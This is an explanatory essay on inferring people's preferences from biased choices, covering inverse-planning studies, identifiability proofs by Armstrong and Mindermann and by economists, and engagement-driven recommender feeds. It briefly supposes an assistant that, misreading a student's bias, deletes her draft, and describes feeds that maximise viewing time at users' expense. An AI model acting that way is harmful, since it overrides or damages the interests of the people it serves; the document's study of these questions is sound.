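A model's own choices don't show how well it explains other people's choices, which fewer tests examine directly. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested this by telling ChatGPT-4o, an older model, that people had chosen 28 units of one made-up currency over 26 of another. The people might have just wanted the larger number, but in every query the model inferred that they preferred the first currency. Considering a second explanation is the main thing Evans and colleagues' learner does, and ChatGPT-4o didn't do it.

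One remedy is to have the language model suggest possibilities and use Bayes' rule to weigh them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested this on a walker looking for lunch. When the Japanese restaurant turned out to be closed, the combined system inferred that she liked Japanese food, while language models alone gave much less probability to the right answers. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to list what else people could have done, because sharing one burrito suggests something different about two people if they could easily have bought two. Generating alternatives this way would help a learner work outside the grid, where researchers have to specify every option in advance.

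None of these tests involves temptation, and human judgement may be a poor guide to it. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared language models' and human raters' predictions of how people would behave in a health programme. The models did about as well as the raters, but both differed from what people actually did. The paper suggests that this is because imagining a behaviour is different from carrying it out. The gym members' forecasts went wrong in the same way.

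## Learning people's biases from simulated choices

The learner that observed Alice and Beth could recognise naivety and false beliefs only because Evans and colleagues had written both into it. Another approach is to learn the choice model itself from data, so nobody has to list the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

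Assuming the wrong bias can lead a learner to infer the wrong preferences. For example, a student might start a paper a month before the deadline, expect it to take two weeks, and still miss the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer instead that she enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant that relied on this learner might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

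### Training a planner

Shah and colleagues model behaviour as the output of a planner, which takes a reward function and a map and returns an action for every place on the map. Their planner is a neural network, so a computer can adjust it in small steps. If the rewards are known, the computer can hold them fixed and adjust the planner until it reproduces the person's choices, including mistakes. It can also hold a known planner fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

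Learning both a person's preferences and her way of planning from scratch doesn't work, because someone who pursues what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always picks the option she likes least. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and wrote two algorithms that each add another assumption.

The known-rewards algorithm needs some tasks in which the person's rewards are already known. It trains the planner on those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others. The near-optimal algorithm works without such tasks and assumes that people plan fairly well. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal person, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real behaviour.

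### Twelve simulated people

The simulated people moved around random grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and any move could send the person sideways by accident. One person planned optimally and five had a bias:

- a naive hyperbolic discounter, like Alice
- a sophisticated one, like Beth
- a myopic person, who noticed only nearby rewards
- an overconfident person, who underestimated the chance of slipping and walked close to penalties
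- an underconfident person, who made long detours around them

Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The learner received 8,000 examples of each person's behaviour, and the known-rewards algorithm also received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

Shah and colleagues scored each learner by having an optimal planner act on the rewards the learner had inferred, then measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner earned. The table shows averages of their results.

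| Learner | People without noise | People with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choices | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choices | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Known-rewards algorithm | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Near-optimal algorithm | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal choices | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner beat assuming either optimal or Boltzmann choices, but for people without noise it did no better than assuming they were optimal. It helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, who most resemble the gym member. For them, the known-rewards algorithm earned about 99%, compared with 75 to 77% for the Boltzmann assumption. The near-optimal algorithm didn't show this gain.

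The gains were modest mainly because a neural network is an inaccurate planner. For the optimal person, an exact planner earned 98%, while the learned planners earned about 87%. The exact planner also earned 96% for the naive discounter and 97% for the sophisticated one, although it assumed neither was biased. So for people whose choices were not noisy, the network's inaccuracy reduced earnings more than wrongly assuming they were unbiased did.

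The scoring was also lenient, because a person who eventually reaches the best square shows the learner where it is, however badly she got there, and the optimal planner then only has to go there and stay. This information is much less useful to a learner that has to weigh one good thing against another, such as a gym member's health against her free evenings.

Without its initial training on an optimal person, the near-optimal algorithm earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, this version predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that had the initial training. The exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because several moves are often equally good. Choosing between these learners by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless.

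Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need something between fixed assumptions and pure data, at least until neural planners improve. They also point out that people's biases probably differ between tasks. Someone may plan her work carefully and her exercise badly, and using a planner trained on her work would then lead to wrong inferences about her preferences from her visits to the gym.

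### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a learner could infer if it had the correct choice model from the start. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines optimal planning:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of the average of r + δ × V(s′)

Here V(s) is the value of being in place s, and r is the reward for moving from s to s′. The average is over all the places the action might lead to. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of the equation, with a parameter that sets how strong the bias is.

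| Part changed | Resulting biases |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| The chances of each outcome | Illusion of control, optimism, pessimism |
| The reward r | Loss aversion and reduced sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding r to later value | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | A low δ, a short planning horizon, hyperbolic discounting |

In 20 random environments, every kind of bias except the change to the reward had at least one strength at which simulated people revealed more about their rewards than optimal ones did. The researchers had expected biased people to reveal less.

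A simulated driver's preferences were easier to infer when she planned less far ahead. She wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and the learner had to infer which of four weights she put on speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner typically gave the true weight a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. When she planned only three steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the typical probability rose to 50%.

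Even random mistakes can be informative. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and always chooses the better drink orders tea every time, whether her preference is slight or strong. A Boltzmann-rational person orders tea more often the more she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that in cases like this the noisy person's behaviour can reveal her reward function completely, while the optimal person's reveals nothing. To infer the reward function this way, the learner must already know α.

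### A wide detour around a small risk

Exaggerated caution can be informative in the same way. Suppose a walker passes a frozen pond, and falling in would be as bad for her as walking L extra steps. She has a 2% chance of falling in if she walks at the edge, and no chance if she stays at least one step away from it. Each step she keeps from the edge adds one step to her walk.

An optimal walker compares one extra step with 2% of L. She stays one step away from the edge if L is above 50, so her path is the same whether L is 60 or 6,000.

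Another walker overestimates the danger. She believes that the risk only halves with each step away from the edge, from 1% at one step to 0.5% at two, 0.25% at three and 0.125% at four. Moving from two steps to three cuts the risk she perceives by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth the extra step if L is above 400. Moving from three to four cuts it by only 0.125 points, which is worth it if L is above 800. If she keeps three steps away, L must be between 400 and 800.

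The size of L matters when the learner chooses a new route for the walker. Suppose one route is three steps shorter but has an actual 1% chance of a fall. This route suits a walker with L = 60, whose expected loss from the risk is only 0.6 steps, but not one with L = 600, whose expected loss is 6 steps. The learner can distinguish these two values of L from the cautious walker's path, but not from the optimal walker's.

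This works only if the learner knows how she misjudges the risk. If it assumes that she knows the true risk, it has to explain her wide detour as an error or a taste for longer walks. If it has the right bias but assumes that she thinks the risk falls to a third with each step, it will put L between 675 and 2,025, which is too high but still leads to the safe route. The worst mistake would be to attribute the bias to an optimal walker with L = 6,000. This walker keeps one step away, so the learner would put L between 100 and 200 and send her along the dangerous route.

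### The cost of the wrong model

Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treated people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one example, a person takes a small nearby reward because she plans too few steps ahead to notice a larger one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

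A roughly correct model was often good enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choices. It could still do better even if it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low δ and a short planning horizon. But it needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from an optimal one.

Some researchers keep the Boltzmann formula and adjust α instead. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting α for each response, because if α is lowered for every response to a question that tends to provoke a bias, the learner also gives less weight to responses from people who avoided the bias.

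### How far a small error can spread

No model will match real people exactly, so it also matters how quickly errors in the inferred reward grow with errors in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic result for the worst case and an optimistic one for more ordinary cases.

In the worst case, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner's model predicts in every situation, and the learner can still infer a badly wrong reward function. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single quantity θ determines how much she likes each number. She follows the Boltzmann formula, except that if θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny interval, which happens to contain the number the learner saw her pick. If the interval is narrow enough, this exception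 hardly affects her behaviour overall. But it makes her choice overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, and the learner has no way of knowing that.

Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the proof has to place the exception exactly where the data fall. They also prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the model and the person's behaviour, provided that, roughly, making something more rewarding never turns people away from it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, but their experiments suggest that many natural biases satisfy it.

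The guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive an upper bound on the divergence for a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor. If there are four possible actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the learner assumes a factor of 0.99 when the person's is 0.98, the bound is 400, about twice the largest possible divergence.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that improving the model of human behaviour helps. Ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true model of human play. They then gave the learner models that mixed this program with near-optimal play. The more closely a model resembled the program,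 the smaller the error in the pad's inferred position.

This test was favourable because every change moved the model directly towards the right answer. A researcher improving a real choice model might correct one bias but leave another that had been cancelling it out.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, partly because they measure the error differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers that define two reward functions, but similar numbers can imply opposite preferences, as when tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee in one function and 0.01 less in the other. Skalse and Abate compare how two reward functions rank all the ways a person could behave. A wrong α doesn't change this ranking, since it only scales the differences in value. But if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the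 inferred ranking can be almost unrelated to the true one.

Suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 1 to her, or go via a shop, which is worth nothing to her on either leg. Her discount factor is 0.98, but the learner assumes 0.99. A second reward function adds 990 for going to the shop and subtracts 1,000 for going home from there. With a factor of 0.99 these changes cancel out, since 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the learner can't distinguish the second function from the true one. With her actual factor, the shop route is worth 990 − 980 = 10, which is more than going straight home. If the learner inferred the second function and someone later corrected only the discount factor, the machine would send her to the shop. If the added and subtracted amounts were a hundred times larger, an error of 0.0001 in the discount factor would have the same effect.

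A wrong belief about what actions do causes the same problem. Suppose a person on a slippery floor tries to step right and is equally likely to move directly right or along either adjacent diagonal. Her average reward is 1 if every outcome is worth 1, and also if moving directly right is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2. On a firm floor, where she always moves directly right, the first reward function rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

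These are also worst cases. A learner that assigned a very low prior probability to a trip to the shop being worth 990 would seldom infer that value. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. But they object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true of real data.

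The gym example had a restriction of this kind. The benefit of a visit was the only unknown reward, and the learner knew how much effort a visit could take. Treating a partially naive member as fully naive then lowered the inferred benefit only from $45 to $38. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that researchers will not be able to eliminate errors in the choice model outside very narrow settings, so they need to know which errors a learner can tolerate.

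### Fitting a cognitive model to real choices

Simulations can't show which errors real people make. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fitted a choice model from cognitive science to four sets of human choices. The model is meant to explain context effects, in which adding an option changes how people choose between the others.

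Suppose 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% choose a trip to London, both with free coffee. If we then add the same London trip without coffee as a third option, 40% choose London with coffee. The Boltzmann formula can't produce this increase, because under the formula, adding an option always lowers the probability of every other option.

The computationally rational choice model assumes that people choose as well as they can with imperfect information about their options. For example, a traveller has only a rough idea of how much she would enjoy each trip, but she can compare trips feature by feature, with occasional mistakes. When she sees that a trip to London with coffee is better than the same trip without it, she raises her estimate of the trip with coffee, because an option that is better than another is more likely to be good. Her tastes haven't changed, and a learner that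 accounts for these comparisons can still infer them.

Calculating the model exactly takes too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. They also made a combined version that learns from data how the available options change the weight people give to each feature. They compared both with the Boltzmann formula and with a model that learns only these changes in weight. The table, calculated from their results, shows the typical probability each model gave to the option people chose.

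| Choice | Guessing | Boltzmann | Learned weights | Computationally rational | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 33% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Voting districts | 50% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Cars | 17% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Rental properties | 33% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 54.6% |

The combined model predicted best or equal best on three of the four, but by small margins. The models differed much more in the values they inferred. In the voting data, people had judged which of two districts was more compact, and some groups had separately ranked six larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues used the pairwise choices to predict the rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the Boltzmann formula scored 0.16 and the computationally rational model 0.62. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with pedestrians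 and drivers, where a better choice model improved the predictions but left the inferred rewards much the same.

The result depends on how De Peuter and colleagues fitted the model. They had to steer it towards treating most of the inconsistency as noise in people's estimates of value, probably because participants had different ideas of what compact means. Without this steering, its score was −0.17, worse than the Boltzmann formula. They also used one of the six rankings to decide how strongly to steer it, then included that ranking in the test. Compactness is a judgement about shapes, so the test doesn't show that the model can infer what people want for themselves.

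The model was more useful when the learner could choose its questions. De Peuter and colleagues tested this on recorded answers from 75 people who had compared rental properties, selecting at each step the question expected to reveal the most about that person. After every answer from the first to the twenty-fifth, both versions of their model predicted the person's remaining choices better than the Boltzmann formula or the learned weights did.

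Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, apply the same idea to whole tasks. Their simulated people pay to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree before choosing a path through it. These people differ in how many steps ahead they plan and how many uncovered rewards they remember. In a tree only two steps deep, planning two steps ahead looks the same as planning three. Dubey and colleagues calculated in advance how informative each tree was likely to be, and found that no single tree was best for every purpose. Inferring how far ahead someone plans may therefore require a different task from inferring both that and how much she remembers.

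## Proofs that choices alone do not separate preference from bias

Choosing informative tasks helps a learner only if it already has a rough idea of how people turn what they want into actions. Without one, even a record of what a person would do in every possible situation is consistent with any preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this and argued that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Economists have a narrower result that is in some ways more troubling, because it holds even for a person who is rational apart from present bias.

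### One smoker, five explanations

Like Shah and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann model behaviour as a reward function and a planner that turns it into actions. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a lack of data can't be the problem. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if together they produce exactly those actions.

A smoker never buys cigarettes on her morning shopping trip but accepts one whenever a friend offers it in the evening. Each row of the table gives an explanation that fits both behaviours.

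| Planner | Reward function | How a machine would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | She wants not to smoke | Keep her away from offers |
| Rational | She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation | Leave her alone |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst option | She wants to do anything except what she does | Stop her from doing whatever she chooses |
| Indifferent, ignoring the reward function | She wants nothing | Do anything, since nothing matters to her |
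| Present-biased, but reversed | She wants to smoke | Bring her cigarettes |

The reversed planner in the last row swaps good and bad before it plans. If it is given a wish to smoke, it therefore makes the same choices as a present-biased person who wishes not to smoke.

The indifferent planner is enough to prove the general theorem. It produces the same actions whatever reward function it receives, so a learner could combine it with a wish to quit smoking, a wish to keep smoking or a wish unrelated to smoking.

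Other kinds of ambiguity are less serious. Doubling every value in a reward function doesn't change which options a person prefers. Someone who walks straight home might like being at home or dislike the shop on the other route, but a learner could find out which by watching her in more places. More observation wouldn't help with the smoker, because all five explanations predict the same choices in every situation she could face.

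If a machine has no information about which reward function is right, it can do little to limit the damage. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1 to a person. If it always presses the left one, she could end up 2 worse off than with the right one, because the left might be worth −1 and the right 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. The general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from a 2017 paper by Everitt and co-authors, is that for any strategy there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the maximum possible.

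All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but their reward functions would lead a machine to treat the smoker in five different ways. A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts preference inference with physics, where nobody needs to choose between two theories that make identical predictions because they are equally useful.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

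When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule does not eliminate the anti-rational explanation of the smoker, even though it sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations in the table are all among the simplest.

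Suppose the simplest possible explanation of her behaviour is a program of 1,000,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives her behaviour, so a program for the behaviour alone needs perhaps 50 bits more. Another 50 bits might turn that program into the indifferent explanation, by adding a reward function that is always zero and an instruction to ignore it. About as many bits would instead give the rational explanation, by adding a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the behaviour program would do and 0 to everything else, and an instruction to choose the highest reward. Both explanations are therefore within about 100 bits of the simplest one. Reversing the sensible explanation takes two minus signs, so the explanation that a smoker wants to smoke is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to quit.

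Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these steps are short. They need this condition because someone could design a language that represents the right answer with a single symbol.

The proof shows that the strange explanations are nearly as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible one is more complicated. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such details. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and people sometimes change their minds about it, so an explanation has to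 specify whose judgement to use.

This is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but the smoker's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain contains something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might run that procedure on those goals. The strange explanations would then have to contain the sensible one plus something extra. Simplicity rules commonly halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make a strange explanation about a thousand times less probable than the sensible one.

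But a ten-bit margin is too small to rely on, because its size depends on the programming language. If a language had a command for finding the lowest number in a list but not the highest, the anti-rational explanation would be shorter than the rational one. The smoker's brain also may not divide into goals and a procedure.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalising slow programs as well as long ones, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the behaviour program it contains. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude the three simple explanations but still allow mixtures of them, such as a smoker who is indifferent on weekdays and rational at weekends.

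### Looking inside the head

A learner might do better if it could observe how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her full house loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing as though he does. Alice calls. She might want the money and trust the odds, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Either aim would explain the call, though the two are exact opposites.

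If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code to tell which version she was. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. But the programmer would have to trust that the number labelled as her chance of winning was labelled correctly, and a brain has no labels. In practice we would watch Alice play when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many assumptions about people when we interpret their behaviour this way.

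Even a complete description of a mechanism can fail to settle what it prefers. An earlier forum post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a machine that keeps pressing one button, then a different one after an observer presses a switch. The switch might have overridden the machine's preferences, let it act on preferences it already had, or changed them. One commenter objected that the machine has no more preferences than a retractable pen. The reply was that many human values also shift for reasons that may or may not be relevant. For example, an advertisement that leads someone to buy a product might have informed or manipulated her, and a learner that assumes she is rational will conclude in either case that she likes the product.

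### What people say about themselves

If the smoker says that she wants to quit, a learner with no assumptions about her has to treat the statement as one more thing she does, and each of the five explanations can account for it. The same is true if she pays for a commitment contract. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) compares statements like hers to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally.

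A learner therefore has to make an assumption that it can't prove from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. One example is that people are at least weakly rational, which rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners. Shah and colleagues made a similar assumption when they first trained their planner to imitate an optimal person.

Armstrong considers how many of these assumptions a learner would need. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would teach it roughly what a preference is, and it could then learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and people's accounts of themselves. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too closely intertwined for a few examples to separate. For example, anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number influences what someone pays, is formally very similar to an odd taste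 and has little in common with other biases such as hindsight bias. The learner would then correctly classify cases that resemble its examples but make large mistakes on others.

More reading might not correct those mistakes, because understanding what people write about their preferences already requires some idea of what a preference is. Armstrong's example is a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than war as war is worse than peace. To learn about human preferences from it, a reader has to judge whether Herodotus wrote it and how far his experience applies today. Current language models handle such passages well, which favours the optimistic case. But Liu and colleagues found that a model can interpret people much as other people do and still overestimate how rationally they choose.

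In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the smoker accepts cigarettes but disapproves of doing so, her preferences are the same when she acts and when she judges the act, so the difference must come from a bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions a learner needs, though Martin accepted that the learner would still need some labelled examples. The comparison doesn't show whether her behaviour or her disapproval is biased, since she might disapprove of smoking only because her friends do.

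### Every β fits

The economists' result rests on much stronger assumptions, namely that the person is sophisticated about her present bias, knows how her actions affect her future, and makes choices that follow the logit formula. Rust in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, had already shown that choices alone don't identify such a model even when β is 1. Abbring and colleagues extended this to present bias in a paper they wrote in 2020 that appeared only in 2025. They prove that for every β and δ, exactly one utility function fits the choices perfectly.

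Suppose a gym member goes on 13.9% of evenings. Her log odds of going, ln(0.139/0.861), are −1.82. In the logit model, this is how much more she values going than staying at home on a typical evening. Let u be the immediate utility of going, compared with zero for staying at home, and suppose that going brings a future gain of 4. If δ = 1, then

−1.82 = u + β × 4

If β = 1, u is −5.82, which means she finds exercise very unpleasant and gives the future its full weight. If β = 0.5, u is −3.82, which means she finds exercise less unpleasant and gives the future half its full weight.

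These two explanations lead to different advice. Judged by her long-run preferences, a typical visit is worth −5.82 + 4 = −1.82 in the first case, so she is usually right to stay at home. In the second case it is worth 0.18. If she gave the future its full weight, she would still go on 13.9% of evenings in the first case, and on 54% in the second. The advice changes when β is about 0.54, close to the average of 0.55 that Carrera and colleagues estimated for gym members.

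Watching her for longer would only let the learner estimate the 13.9% more precisely. The proof works backwards from the last period, when there is no future to consider, so the log odds give the utility directly. The learner can then calculate how much her situation in that period matters to her, subtract the discounted difference from the log odds one period earlier, and continue back to the start. This procedure finds utilities that fit her choices for any β and δ, so the choices can't rule out any values of β and δ.

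### Changing only the future

To measure β, a learner needs something that changes the future payoff but not the present one. Economists call the assumption that the present payoff doesn't change an exclusion restriction. Suppose the member's insurer announces a bonus for anyone who is fit at next month's check-up, which raises her future gain from 4 to 5 but doesn't make tonight's exercise easier. She will now go on 30% of evenings if β = 1 and on 21% if β = 0.5.

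Abbring and colleagues apply this idea to margarine. Shoppers tend to stick with the brand they bought last, so today's purchase affects later ones. A rival brand's price today helps to predict its future prices, but shouldn't affect how much a shopper enjoys the brand she buys. An earlier analysis of the same purchases, which assumed no present bias, estimated δ at 0.41 a week. Something four weeks away would then get only 3% of its weight, which is implausibly low for ordinary impatience. Abbring and colleagues allowed for present bias, but the published version omits their estimates because they no longer have access to the data.

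An exclusion restriction is also an assumption about what people value. A shopper might enjoy her margarine more when the rival brand is expensive, because she feels she got a bargain. The insurer's bonus might make tonight's exercise feel more worthwhile and therefore less unpleasant.

The member's response to the bonus reveals only the product βδ, because a payoff one period away has a weight of β × δ. To separate β from δ, a learner also needs to see how the member responds to changes in payoffs further ahead. A present-biased person with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 and an unbiased person with δ = 0.4 both give a weight of 0.4 to a payoff one period away, but they give weights of 0.20 and 0.16 to a payoff two periods away. If each has an even chance of going, an extra payoff of 1 two periods away raises that chance to 55% for the first person and 54% for the second, ignoring any effect on what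 they do in between. The learner has to work out β and δ from that difference of one percentage point.

Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 over three periods. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method found both values. When they repeated the estimation on 100 random data sets, the estimates of β and δ varied widely, but their product stayed fairly close to 0.4. When they used a model without present bias, their estimate of δ was 0.40.

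Even preference reversals, the suggested alternative, are evidence of bias only under an assumption about tastes. In Richard Thaler's well-known example, someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. The reversal might reflect a bias toward the present, or she might just be hungry today.

The method also doesn't readily extend to naive people. To calculate how much the future matters to someone, a learner has to know what she expects to do later. If she is sophisticated, it can use what she later does, but a naive person expects to make choices that she never makes, so they don't appear in the data. Fang and Wang proposed a proof for partially naive people in a 2015 paper on mammography, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that it was incorrect. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi proved a result for partially naive people, though only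 for three periods and under particular exclusion restrictions. People's forecasts of their own behaviour, such as a gym member's forecast of her visits, would provide some of the missing information.

### When the learner knows how she discounts

Even a learner that knew exactly how a person discounts the future might not be able to work out what she should do. Skalse and Abate prove this in their paper on non-exponential discounting, where the weight on future rewards doesn't fall by the same proportion each period. Any such discounting can lead people to change their minds as time passes. Besides naive and sophisticated people, Skalse and Abate consider resolute ones, who stick to their original plans.

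The table applies their gym example to all three types. As before, joining lowers utility by 1 and exercising lowers it by 16. An effect one step away counts for half its value, and an effect two steps away counts for a third.

| Type | Benefit below 27 | Between 27 and 32 | Above 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Doesn't join | Joins and exercises | Joins and exercises |
| Naive | Doesn't join | Joins and goes home | Joins and exercises |
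| Sophisticated | Doesn't join | Doesn't join | Joins and exercises |

When someone joins and exercises, the benefit must be above 27 if she is resolute and above 32 if she is not. When she doesn't join, the benefit must be below 32 if she is sophisticated and below 27 otherwise. With exponential discounting, all three types would behave identically, so the learner wouldn't need to know her type.

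Now suppose the learner knows her type and her discounting. It still can't distinguish between these two reward functions.

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −40 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Value at the start of joining and exercising | 1 | 1 |
| Value at the start of joining and going home | −1 | −1 |
| Value at the gym of exercising instead of going home | −1 | −1 |
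| Total without discounting if she joins and exercises | 13 | −7 |

In the second reward function, everything she can do after joining is worth 40 less. At the start, this counts as only 20 less, and joining itself is worth 20 more, which makes up the difference. All three types therefore behave the same way under both reward functions, even if their choices are Boltzmann-rational. But a machine that removed her discounting would send her to exercise under the first and advise her not to join under the second. The second is not absurd either, since it describes someone who enjoys signing up and then feels bad about it whatever she does.

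Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function has such a counterpart in nearly all environments if the machine discounts the next step differently from the person. Their proofs cover only tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps.

Economists avoid this particular ambiguity by assuming that one option, such as going home, has a utility of zero in every situation. This is why Abbring and colleagues found exactly one utility function for each β and δ. They acknowledge that economists can't test this assumption with choice data. The assumption would be false for a member who feels guilty about going home when she has paid to exercise.

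## Feeds that people use more than they wish

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a feed, already infer the preferences of billions of people from their behaviour. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or staying on a post for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that such a ranking treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the post.

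Limited self-control can make a feed look more valuable to someone than it is, because she scrolls for longer than she had planned. A recommender that treats her scrolling as a measure of what she values will then give her more of the same. A gym member who skips sessions she had planned causes the opposite error, because she makes exercise look less valuable to her than it is.

### An impulsive self and a reflective one

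*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that is trying to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope that the host will take the bowl away.

In the model, a user watches one video after another. Each video has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, and if it does, she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. Her reflective self gets an average value of v from each video until she has had enough, and after each video she still wants more with probability q. For every video she watches, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time.

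On average, she wants to watch 1/(1 − q) videos, and then watches another p/(1 − p) only because her impulsive self carries on. So

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value of the session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self is sophisticated. If she expects the session to be worth less than nothing, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that she wants five videos. The platform can offer her science videos or celebrity gossip. She values the two equally while she still wants to watch, but the gossip is harder to stop watching.

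| Feed | p | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Gossip | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

A platform that maximises session length picks the gossip, which keeps her watching 71% longer but is worth about a fifth as much to her.

If the platform keeps raising p, her sessions get longer until p reaches 0.83, when she watches ten videos and gets no net value from them. If p rises any further, she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the feed with the longest sessions always gives the user no net value. This would also explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

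An observer cannot detect this from session length, because someone who wanted nine videos, and whose impulsive self never interfered, would also watch nine, and her session would be worth 9 instead of 1.

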